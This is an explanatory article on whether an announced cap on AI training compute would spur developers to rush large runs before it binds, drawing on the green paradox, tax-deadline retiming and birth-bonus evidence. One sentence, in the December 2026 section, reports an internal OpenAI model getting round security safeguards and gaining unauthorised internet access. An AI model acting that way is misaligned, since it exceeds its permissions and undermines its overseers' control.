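# Racing to Train AI Models Before an Announced Compute Cap Takes Effect

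## What a training-compute cap is, and the interval before it binds

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial-intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Its advocates want to slow or halt the development of systems that they believe nobody yet knows how to build safely. No international cap is in force. If governments adopt one, they will first debate, negotiate and sign it, and it will take effect only months or years later. Developers who expect the cap could use that time to finish models it would forbid, temporarily speeding up the AI development it was meant to slow. The strength of this incentive would depend on how high the cap is, how long the wait lasts and which models are exempt.

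### Why a cap would count operations

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications in the number format that computers use for fractions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens compute to the distance a car travels. The car's speed then corresponds to FLOP per second, which is a property of the hardware. A cap on training compute limits the distance, so a developer with few chips can also reach it but takes longer.

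Most people who want a cap would rather limit what models can do. The trouble, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede, is that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Testing afterwards has its own gap: Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for. Compute is a cruder measure, and its link to ability is loosening as training methods improve, but a developer can estimate it before a run starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. The estimate is one multiplication:

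training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format. At that speed, ten thousand of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 1.2 days. Real training runs are slower, and at half the peak speed the same work would take twice as long.

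People disagree about what to count as training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns from a broad body of data. They leave out post-training, the further training that follows. The European Union's AI Act counts both, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Act sets a compute threshold rather than a cap. A developer who crosses the threshold takes on extra duties, such as testing and reporting, but may go on training, whereas a cap would require the developer to stop the run.

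### The caps in published plans

The plan closest to a treaty is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its fifteen articles would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present in the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Sixteen H100 GPUs take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP.

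Much of the draft treaty concerns chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. The draft also bans research into better training methods, because developers with limited compute could otherwise advance through algorithms alone. Enforcement would start with inspections at 24 hours' notice and could escalate to sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A country could leave after twelve months' notice but would have to give up or disable its chips. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

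The draft deliberately sets a low ceiling, slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly published parameters, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By its drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models were already above the ceiling in mid-2025. The draft allows those models to stay in use, partly because anyone can download many of them and inspectors could not recall the copies, but it limits how much more they can be trained.

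Other plans set higher caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only some of which name a compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose "Compute Pause Button" is one of the eight, say that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling, and they want officials to be able to revise the threshold quickly. Andrea Miotti and colleagues set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, as does Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*.

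| Plan | Ceiling on a training run | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (a figure they report from other proposals) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 117 days |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 117 days |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, which affects who could train a model above the cap before it takes effect. Any company with a large data centre could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon, but only the few with the largest clusters could exceed one of 10²⁷, and they would need months.

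### From public debate to the first inspection

Larkfield, an invented developer, owns 100,000 H100s and plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At half of the chips' peak speed, the run would take just under four months, and Larkfield intends to start it in 22 months. Meanwhile, two governments have begun to discuss a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

For eight months there are speeches, open letters and bills, but Larkfield's managers think a treaty unlikely and do not change their plans. In month 9 a newspaper prints the negotiators' draft, and officials tell the industry in private that it is genuine. This counts as the announcement because developers now have good reason to expect the cap for the first time, whether or not any minister has spoken. The governments sign the treaty in month 15, and it enters into force, or binds, in month 24. The interval from announcement to entry into force is therefore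 fifteen months. Real intervals can be longer. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear arms treaty START I in 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks, and that it entered into force in 1994.

Larkfield's planned run would last from month 22 to month 26, and the cap would cut it off halfway through. If Larkfield starts in month 18 instead, it finishes in month 22, two months before the cap takes effect. Whether starting early is worthwhile depends on the treaty's rules for models that already exist.

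Under grandfathering, models made before a cutoff date may stay in use even if they exceed the cap. If the cutoff is the day of entry into force, Larkfield's hurried model is exempt, and the company has a model that competitors may no longer lawfully build. If the cutoff is the day of signature, month 15, the model is not exempt and Larkfield has wasted four months of chip time. The MIRI draft treats a model as existing if its developer created it before entry into force, so developers could create exempt models at any time before the cap takes effect.

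Under rollback, the alternative to grandfathering, the treaty makes developers withdraw, restrict or delete models above the cap that they trained before the cap took effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships. Larkfield gains little by hurrying if it expects the treaty to require rollback and believes the governments will carry it out.

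An anticipatory surge is a rise in an activity caused by the expectation of a limit. Larkfield's surge so far is only retiming, because it trains in month 18 a model it would otherwise have trained in month 22. If the deadline also prompts it to train a second model that it would never have built otherwise, total training rises too. Whether a model counts as retimed or additional depends on the comparison. Without any cap, Larkfield would have trained the first model four months later, but if the cap had come as a surprise, it would not have trained that model at all.

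Inspections come last under the MIRI draft. Inspectors would start watching clusters above 10,000 H100s on the day of entry into force, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines are close to the time each size of cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed: 1.2 days for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000, and 117 days for 100. Small clusters would therefore have little time to complete a forbidden run unobserved. None of this monitoring would start before entry into force, though Scher and colleagues want governments to begin locating large clusters earlier. Officials would then know where Larkfield's chips are, but no one would have the power to stop the run.

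### What an anticipatory surge is not

AI companies have reason to train their next models soon even without a cap. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that American developers at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart". Only the hurry caused by the cap counts as part of the surge. This makes the surge hard to measure, because one has to know when Larkfield would have started training without the cap, and in a fast-moving industry the company itself may not know.

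A slowdown also creates a different pressure, which builds while the limit is in force. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss this as overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Developers under a limit keep finding better algorithms or acquiring chips that they are not allowed to use for larger models, so progress can speed up suddenly when the limit ends or one of them breaks it. They think this counts against a limit only if the later speed-up outweighs the time gained. Because the surge happens before a cap begins, it needs a different remedy from overhang. Larsen and colleagues also want limits on algorithmic progress, but these would not affect a run that finished before the rules applied.

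A developer can evade the cap only once it binds. Training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre is then illegal, and regulators have to find the chips, which is hard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect the search for hidden facilities to become unworkable before other parts of enforcement do, as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Before the cap binds, Larkfield can train such a model legally and openly. Better inspection does not prevent this, except where a developer lies about when it trained a model.

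### Where things stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no international cap on training compute was in force, and no government had announced one for a particular date. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary defines the target by ability and gives no FLOP figure, so a developer could not easily work out which of its planned runs to hurry. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence,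 which is a form of rollback.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and commit to common limits based on that and other measurements. They would not cross those limits until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A loss limit would reflect gains from better methods, which a compute cap misses, and those gains may be large. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. But loss is hard to compare between developers. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that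 Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

None of these proposals is an announcement in the sense relevant to Larkfield, because no developer can yet name a ceiling and a date. That could change quickly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and described growing calls for restrictions on AI development.

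The leading companies' visible moves have been towards delay. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislated speed limits instead.

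These delays were voluntary and short, and companies had no deadline to beat, so the delays are not evidence that companies would hold off on training before a cap. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pre-training and was moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done in any case. Outsiders cannot tell without records of when each run started and stopped, and they would need the same records to recognise a surge in training before a cap.

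## The argument that an announced limit speeds up what it limits

Most economic research on the kind of rush that tempts Larkfield concerns coal and oil. Governments often announce climate policies years before they take effect, and owners of mines and wells can keep selling in the meantime. Hans-Werner Sinn, an economist at the Ifo Institute in Munich, argued in *Public policies against global warming* (2008) that owners who expect greener policies to lower the future price of their fuel will extract it faster, so policies meant to slow global warming accelerate it. He called this the green paradox.

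### Sinn's premises

The argument depends on four conditions. The stock of fuel is fixed, so an owner who sells a barrel this year cannot sell it later. Owners compare what a barrel earns now with what they expect it to earn in the future. The announced policy lowers those expected earnings. No tax or limit applies to sales yet.

Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, puts the most weight on the fixed stock of fuel, which he contrasts with cars. A carmaker builds fewer cars if demand falls, but oil is already in the ground, and extracting it usually costs little compared with what it sells for. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, put Saudi Arabia's extraction cost at under $10 a barrel for most fields, against a price of $60 to $80. When future demand looks weak, an owner with margins like these has good reason to sell oil sooner rather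 than leave it unsold.

How owners weigh now against later follows a rule that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931. Suppose oil sells for $80 a barrel, costs $10 to extract, and the interest rate is 5%. An owner who extracts a barrel today can invest the $70 profit and have $73.50 in a year. An owner who waits does equally well only if the price rises by $3.50. If owners expect a smaller rise, they sell more now, which pushes today's price down and leaves less oil for later, until the expected rise is large enough. If they expect a larger rise, they hold back. The market settles where

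interest rate = expected rise in price ÷ (price − extraction cost)

so the profit on a barrel grows at the rate of interest. Where extraction costs nothing, the price itself does.

### A tax that nobody pays yet

A two-period example with invented numbers shows how a future tax changes sales today. Owners hold 100 barrels, which cost nothing to extract. In each period the price in dollars is 150 minus the number of barrels sold. Money invested in the first period grows by 50% by the second, roughly what it would earn in ten years at 4% a year.

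| Policy | Barrels sold now | Barrels sold later | Price now | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | $80 | $120 |
| $25 tax later | 80 | 20 | $70 | $130 |
| $25 tax in both periods | 65 | 35 | $85 | $115 |
| $20 tax now, $30 tax later | 70 | 30 | $80 | $120 |
| Cap of 20 barrels later | 80 | 20 | $70 | $130 |

With no policy, a barrel sells for $80 now and $120 later. Owners gain nothing by moving sales between the two periods, because $80 banked now also grows to $120. If the government announces a $25 tax on second-period sales, owners who kept to their plan would get only $95 for each barrel sold later. They therefore sell more now, until the present price falls to $70. Later buyers then pay $130, of which owners keep $105, the same amount they would have from selling now and banking the $70. Present sales rise from 70 barrels to 80 before anyone has paid the tax.

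The surge comes from the difference in tax between the two periods. If the same $25 tax applies from the start, owners sell fewer barrels now than they would with no tax, because a dollar of tax costs them less if they pay it later. Sinn's general rule is that owners extract sooner if the present value of the loss a policy causes per barrel grows over time, later if it shrinks, and at the same pace if it stays constant. In the table's fourth row, the tax rises at the rate of interest, so its present value stays constant and sales don't change.

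The last row is the closest to a compute cap. Sinn concluded that only binding global limits on quantity could reliably slow warming. Such a limit does prevent a surge once it is in force, but announcing it in advance causes one before it takes effect. *Going Full Circle* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2013) models a cap on emissions that governments announce today and enforce later. In the model, extraction jumps at the announcement, but by less when buyers respond less to a lower price. The paper also cites work by Jus and Meier showing that a government sets off the same effect if it reaches the promised date and postpones the policy again.

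### More emissions now, or more damage in total

A rise in present emissions does not by itself make a policy harmful. *Too Much Oil* (Gerlagh, 2010) therefore distinguishes a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise now, from a strong one, in which the total discounted damage from present and future emissions also rises.

Suppose each barrel in the example does $10 of damage if burned now and $8, in present value, if burned later. The damage is $940 without a policy and $960 under the future tax, so the strong paradox holds as well as the weak one. If the tax also made the ten least accessible barrels not worth extracting, so that owners sold 75 now and 15 later, only the weak paradox would hold. Present emissions would still be higher than without the tax, but the damage would fall to $870.

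Gerlagh worked out when each form appears if cheaper clean energy is the threat to fuel owners, and he notes that announced carbon prices can have the same effect. Both forms arise if the fuel stock is fixed, extraction costs are constant and the clean fuel is a perfect substitute for oil. If extraction costs rise steadily as the easy deposits run out, owners still sell more at first but leave some fuel in the ground permanently, and the strong form does not arise. Neither form arises if the clean fuel is an imperfect substitute that becomes more expensive as its use expands. The second and third cases are more realistic, because the world will have to stop burning fuel before the supply runs out. By Gerlagh's figures, coal reserves alone hold roughly 500 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, while keeping warming below two degrees meant emitting well under 500 billion tonnes from 2010 onwards.

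### What fuel markets did when a limit was coming

Sinn's own evidence is thin. He points out that oil in April 2015 cost about as much, after inflation, as just before the price jump of May 1979, and that Germany, with under 2% of the world's lignite (a soft brown coal), accounted for 17% of its extraction. Fear of the Green Party might explain Germany's high share, but so might many other things, and Sinn himself mentions Middle Eastern owners' fear of expropriation as another reason to pump oil early. A better test would require evidence of when owners changed their expectations about a coming limit.

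The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped greenhouse-gas emissions across the American economy. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but the effort failed in the Senate the following year. People could bet on the outcome at Intrade, an online prediction market, where a contract paid one dollar if the United States set up a system of tradable emission permits by the end of 2010. The contract's price in cents was therefore a rough daily estimate of the percentage probability, and it peaked at 57. Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in this price from May 2009 to December 2010 with changes in oil futures, contracts that fix a price for delivery between one and 24 months ahead, while controlling for stock market movements.

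Oil became cheaper when the bill became more likely to pass. A move from certain failure to certain passage would have lowered futures prices by 3.44%, or by 7.08% based only on days when the odds moved by at least five points. Norman and Schlenker use the lower figure and an estimate of how buyers respond to price to calculate that passing the bill would have raised world oil use by about 2% before its limits took effect. In a version released earlier in 2024, they estimated 2 to 4%.

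The price result holds up under several checks. The oil price on a given day had no relation to the next day's change in the odds, as expected if news about the bill moved the market. Copper and aluminium prices, which also rise and fall with the stock market, did not respond, so fear of slower economic growth is an unlikely cause. American oil inventories shrank as prices fell, whereas a drop in demand would normally have raised them. The 2% figure for extra oil use is less certain, because Norman and Schlenker derived it from prices rather than observing consumption. The betting market was also small, with only 12 contracts traded on the median day that had any trading.

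The evidence for coal comes from a single weekend in April 2010, when Senator Lindsey Graham walked out of the group writing the Senate's version of the bill, just before its planned unveiling. In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) found that coal futures then earned unusually high returns, apparently because firms stored more coal once a carbon price looked less likely. In a 2013 draft, Lemoine put the price rise at $1.30 per short ton. Lemoine also estimated that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide before it collapsed. But the Deepwater Horizon oil spill unfolded in the same week, and Norman and Schlenker point out that it is unclear exactly when traders learned of Graham's decision. In their own daily data, they found no statistically significant effect on coal, perhaps because air-quality rules already restricted its use.

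Lemoine's 2013 draft is also relevant to limits that never take effect. If the bill had passed, it would have cut emissions after 2013 and in total. It did not pass, so no later cut made up for the extra coal that people burned while the Senate was debating it. A compute cap that governments seriously discuss and then abandon could likewise cause a surge in training with no later reduction.

Unlike Waxman-Markey, the Acid Rain Program became law when President George H. W. Bush signed it in November 1990. From January 1995, it required 263 of the dirtiest generating units in the United States to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Owners of coal mines, especially those with high-sulphur coal, had four years' warning. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox*, tested whether coal became cheaper in those years, and whether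 power plants burned more of it or switched to dirtier grades. They compared the plants due to come under the cap in 1995 with others that older federal rules already constrained.

Mine owners behaved as Sinn predicted, and coal became cheaper, but the plants could not or would not take much more of it. Coal use at the plants as a whole did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and if anything they bought cleaner coal. Only those with enough flexibility in the coal market increased their use. Plants bought most of their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, and many already ran as close to full capacity as they could. In some states, regulators had to approve each company's plan for complying with the law, and plants there bought coal with less sulphur.

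An announced limit may also lead investors to cut back before it takes effect. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018) describes simulations by Nico Bauer and colleagues in which investors start to leave coal power ten years before a carbon price begins. A power station takes decades to pay for itself, so fewer are worth building once a carbon price is on the way. In the simulations, emissions fall by 5 to 20% before the policy starts. Oil producers pump more in some simulations, but the extra oil is much less than the coal left unburned. Emissions rise overall only if the carbon price is very low and does not begin until around 2050 or later. The model assumes that governments can commit themselves years ahead and that investors believe them.

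Norman and Schlenker discuss a similar model for oil, by Kellogg. When demand falls to zero over 75 years in that model, new wells stop being worth drilling and some oil stays in the ground. If 15% of demand survives, however, producers again extract nearly all the oil. Whether an announcement speeds up or slows down fuel use therefore depends partly on how much new investment that use requires.

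### Which premises hold for AI training

Training an AI model takes chip time and electricity, but it does not use up a fixed stock that later runs will need, which weakens the analogy with oil considerably. Developers cannot save an idle chip hour in March for April, so they already have reason to keep their chips busy. In Sinn's terms, a model is more like a car than a barrel of oil, and Hotelling's rule gives no reason to expect a surge.

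The lack of a fixed stock does not rule out a surge, because people can hurry for other reasons. Lemoine's draft describes a model by Smulders and colleagues that has no exhaustible resource. Households that expect a carbon price save more to soften its effect, and their savings pay for more machinery, which uses more energy before the price begins. The lack of a fixed stock can even make a surge worse. In the simplest oil model, every extra barrel burned now leaves one fewer for later, but a second AI model that Larkfield trains only because of the deadline takes nothing away from later ones.

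The premise that a future limit lowers later value holds for training but not for trained models, which makes the case for a surge stronger than in Sinn's version. Unlike fuel, which burns once, a model is a file that its developer can copy to any number of machines and use for years. Sinn's oil owner hurries to avoid a loss, but under grandfathering Larkfield would hurry to make a gain. A cap that stops rivals from building an equally large model makes an exempt one scarcer, much as a ban can raise the price of goods made before it. In the two-period example, the cap raised the later price from $120 to $130, so an owner with a guaranteed right to sell under it would have done well to wait. A developer can get the equivalent of that right only by training early.

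Each exempt model gives its developer less of an advantage if more developers finish before the cap takes effect. The advantage also fades as training methods improve. Larkfield's planned model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, so once better methods cut the compute needed to a fifth, any rival with enough chips could lawfully build its equal. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into better training methods, and if enforced, that ban would keep exempt models valuable for longer.

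AI developers look ahead, but so do their investors. Bauer's result suggests that a credible cap might discourage investors from funding the data centres that very large runs need. This would matter most if the cap were announced long before it took effect. Larkfield has only fifteen months, so most of the chips it could use are already installed, and the money spent on them is gone whether or not it trains early. Even with several years' notice, investors might keep building, because the same chips can run finished models for customers. The investment effect therefore weakens the case for a surge less in AI than in coal power, unless governments announce the cap many years ahead.

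The law doesn't limit compute until the cap takes effect, though a developer can still run short of chips. In the case of the Acid Rain Program, the surge stopped at the coal suppliers' customers, since cheap coal increases emissions only if a power plant burns it. A developer that trains its own models can speed up without waiting for an outside buyer to respond. Competition still restrains the surge, because developers that hurry at the same time drive up each other's costs for chips and engineers.

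Gerlagh's distinction between the weak and strong forms also applies to compute caps. An announced cap produces the weak form if developers train more above the ceiling during the interval than they would have if no cap were expected. The strong form requires the total danger to be greater than with no cap at all, which cannot be determined by adding up FLOP. A cap that lasted for decades might prevent far more training than it brought forward. But Lemoine's draft notes that the later savings from a carbon price outweigh the early emissions only if those emissions do not push the climate over a threshold. People who want a compute cap fear a similar threshold in AI, a single model capable enough to do irreversible harm. If a model rushed through before the cap crossed that threshold, the training runs the cap later prevented would not make up for the harm.

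### When rushing pays

Since a developer is not emptying a stock, a simpler comparison than Hotelling's will do. Rushing pays when

e × V > C

Here e is the chance that the finished model will be exempt. V is the value of having an exempt model, rather than not having it, once the cap is in force, given what rivals have. C is the extra cost of finishing early instead of on the original schedule, such as higher prices for chip time, other projects put aside, and a worse model because the team had less time to prepare.

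If V = $10 billion, C = $1 billion and e = 0.8, the expected value of rushing is 0.8 × $10 billion = $8 billion, which is $7 billion more than it costs. These numbers are invented. With the same V and C, rushing would still pay at any e above 0.1, so a developer might hurry even if it thought an exemption unlikely. At e = 0.8, waiting would be the better choice only if the extra cost exceeded $8 billion.

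The chance e accounts for everything that could go wrong. The run might finish late, the treaty might set an earlier cutoff date, or governments might withdraw the exemption. The treaty might also fail, which would leave nothing to be exempt from and let rivals train models just as large. The possibility of failure explains why Larkfield did nothing during the first eight months of speeches and bills. If its managers gave the treaty a 5% chance, e could be no higher than 0.05, and rushing would have cost $1 billion for an expected return of at most $0.5 billion. The draft leaked in month 9 barely changed V or C, but it could have raised e from 0.05 to 0.8.

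The rule assumes that a developer cares only about the average outcome. A company that could not survive losing $1 billion might hold back at odds that a richer one would accept. A company that expected to be ruined without an exempt model might rush at worse odds, though one can also treat that fear as a larger V. Earnings from the model before the cap takes effect would reduce C, since the developer would recover part of the expense even if the exemption fell through. C includes only the developer's own costs, so the rule leaves out any danger that a hurried model poses to other people.

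## What tax deadlines show about moving activity forward

Tax changes provide better data on rushing than fuel markets do. Governments usually publish a new rate months before it applies, and tax offices record what people earned or sold before and after the change. Economists can therefore estimate how much of a surge was activity shifted from another date and how much would not otherwise have happened.

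### Measuring the surge and the gap after it

Suppose a government announces a tax on furnaces from 1 January. Without the tax, shops would sell 1,000 a month. These numbers are invented.

| Month | Sales without the tax | Actual sales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| December | 1,000 | 1,400 | +400 |
| January | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| February | 1,000 | 850 | −150 |
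| March | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| Each later month | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |

Shops sell 500 extra furnaces before the tax starts (the excess) and 600 fewer than they otherwise would from January to March (the shortfall). The sum, −100, understates the rush's net effect on sales because part of the shortfall is a lasting response to the higher price. Sales settle at 950 a month because furnaces now cost more, which accounts for 50 missing sales a month, or 150 by the end of March. The other 450 are purchases that customers moved forward into November and December. The remaining 50 of the 500 extra furnaces are a net increase, sold to households that would not have bought one without the deadline.

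Anyone who compared only December with January would think the tax had cut sales by more than half, when the lasting fall is 5%.

The method's weak point is the column of sales without the tax, which nobody can observe. Economists estimate it from past trends or from similar people whom the tax does not affect. They also have to decide how long to keep counting sales. If some December customers had planned to replace their furnaces three years later, the 50 "extra" sales were retimed too, and the resulting drop in sales will be too far off and too spread out to notice.

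### Britain's 50% tax rate

In its 2009 Budget, the British government announced that from April 2010 it would tax income above £150,000 at 50% instead of 40%. People who could choose when to be paid, such as company owners who set their own dividends, had about a year to take income early.

In 2012 the tax authority, HMRC, published its estimate of the response. *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate* (Browne and Phillips, 2017) describes how HMRC estimated what top earners would have received without the change. HMRC measured how their incomes had moved in earlier years with share prices and with the incomes of people earning £115,000 to £150,000, then projected that relationship forward. Actual income in 2009–10 was about £18 billion above the projection. The following year it was £87 billion, against a projected £107 billion, according to HMRC figures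 quoted in the BBC's *Budget 2012*.

HMRC attributed £12.3 billion of that £20 billion shortfall to income that people had already taken early. The other £7.7 billion was the lasting response, which could include working less or avoiding more tax. People had also brought forward £5.7 billion of income from later years. According to *The additional rate of income tax*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, the retiming probably raised tax bills by £6.1 billion in 2009–10 and lowered them by £5.0 billion, £1.4 billion and £0.6 billion in the next three years. These figures sum to a net loss of £0.9 billion, because the government taxed the early income at the lower rate.

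Browne and Phillips, then both at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, repeated the analysis with fuller tax returns. They estimated a similar excess, £17.1 billion, but a smaller first-year shortfall, £16.2 billion. HMRC's early data had shown the comparison group's income rising by 6%, but it fell by 4%, so even without the new rate top earners would probably have done worse than the early data suggested.

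Browne and Phillips also questioned how HMRC had divided the early income between later years. HMRC assumed that people who took at least an extra year's income in 2009–10 would have none left to report the next year, but many still reported some. They estimated that only 45% of the early income came from 2010–11, compared with HMRC's figure of about 70%. With the same data, the lower share nearly doubles the estimated lasting response in 2010–11. Some top earners may also have delayed income in the hope of a tax cut, and the rate did fall to 45% in 2013. The margins of error are wide enough to include HMRC's original estimate of the lasting response. The surge was easy to see, but two years of data were not enough to determine how much of the later fall was due to people having taken income early.

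### American share options and Danish pay

In 1993 the United States raised its tax rate on income above $250,000 from 31% to 39.6%. Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the pay of several thousand executives in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000). Many held share options, which let them buy their company's shares at a price fixed in advance. They owed tax on the profit only when they used the options, so they could choose which year it was taxed. An article from Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that the executives' average taxable income rose by $242,000, or 27%, in 1992 and fell by $179,000 in 1993. Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, cashed in almost $200 million of options on 30 November 1992 and none the next year.

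Economists express such responses as an elasticity, the percentage change in taxable income for each 1% change in the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. The 1993 tax increase cut that share from 69 cents to 60.4, or by about 12.5%, so an elasticity of 1 would mean a 12.5% fall in income. Goolsbee found a short-run elasticity above 1, but after one year it was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero, so almost all of the apparent response was a change in the timing of income.

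Taxes may not explain the whole surge. Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, reproduced Goolsbee's result but attributed much of the 1992 peak to rising share prices, which had made options more profitable to exercise. They also found no similar shift in timing around the two tax reforms of the 1980s.

The second of those reforms, passed in 1986, did make investors rush to sell. It ended the favourable treatment of long-term capital gains, the profits on assets such as shares, which the government had taxed at no more than 20% since 1981. Investors had nearly four months between the law's passage and the change, according to *Tax-Induced Trading* (Bolster, Lindsey and Mitrusi, 1989). *Tax Reform and Realizations of Capital Gains in 1986* (Burman, Clausing and O'Hare, 1994) examined records of asset sales and called responses to temporary rates like this one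 "dramatic". An investor can take a gain early without giving up the investment, by selling a share at the old rate and buying an identical one the same day.

Denmark's 2010 tax reform gave people a reason to delay income rather than bring it forward. Parliament passed the reform seven months before the top tax rate on earnings fell from 63% to 56% on 1 January 2010. Employers could legally pay wages up to six months late, so well-paid staff could save tax by asking for their December pay in January. In *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov (2016) used monthly payroll records to compare 219,179 private-sector employees who stood to gain with others who earned slightly less and had little reason to wait.

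The better-paid group's wages were 3% below the expected level in November, 5% below in December and 9% above in January. The combined shortfall of 8% of a month's pay almost matches January's 9% excess. The elasticity was 0.1 when measured over two full years, but it fell to 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when Kreiner and colleagues left out those three months. The reform was meant to encourage work, and a study using only annual figures could have mistaken delayed pay for extra work.

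Yet fewer than 3% of those who stood to gain moved any pay, even though moving a month's wages would have raised their take-home pay for that month by 18%. In a telephone survey, only 17% of this group knew both that waiting would save tax and that it was legal. Even among those who knew, only about 5.5% appear to have moved pay. Employers also had to agree. Among those in firms with fewer than 25 employees, between 5 and 6% moved pay, compared with about 1% in the largest firms and apparently nobody in the public sector.

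### Births on either side of a bonus

In May 2004 the Australian government announced a $3,000 payment for every child born from 1 July. *Born on the first of July* (Gans and Leigh, 2009) reports that parents had seven weeks' notice and estimates that they moved more than 1,000 births, mostly by delaying Caesareans and other planned deliveries (Harvard IQSS, *Gans and Leigh on the "Baby Bump"*). More babies were born on 1 July 2004 than on any other day in the study's records, which began in 1975.

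The length of pregnancy makes it possible to distinguish retimed births from additional ones, because no couple could conceive a child in response to the bonus and have it by July. Akyol and Vergili (2026) point out in *Future of Bonus Babies* that births could reflect such decisions only from about February 2005. Their earlier work found that the bonus did increase births, mostly among mothers with little or no taxable income. The payment therefore shifted the timing of births within weeks and increased their number months later.

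Spain set the opposite kind of deadline in May 2010, when its government announced that it would stop paying a €2,500 bonus for babies born after 31 December. Borra, González and Sevilla (2016) found that more than 2,000 families brought births forward from January to December. The change in timing alone did harm, as the babies weighed about 250 grams less at birth and together had more than 600 additional hospital stays in their first months.

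### Electric cars before and after September 2025

American buyers of electric cars faced a similar deadline when two federal tax credits, worth up to $7,500 a car, ended on 30 September 2025. They learned of the date in July, and sales set records in August and September, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Record EV sales in the US as tax credit disappears*. Battery-electric cars made up 12% of car and light-truck sales in September, then less than 6% in each remaining month of the year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electric vehicle sales fell as hybrid vehicle sales continued to rise* (2026).

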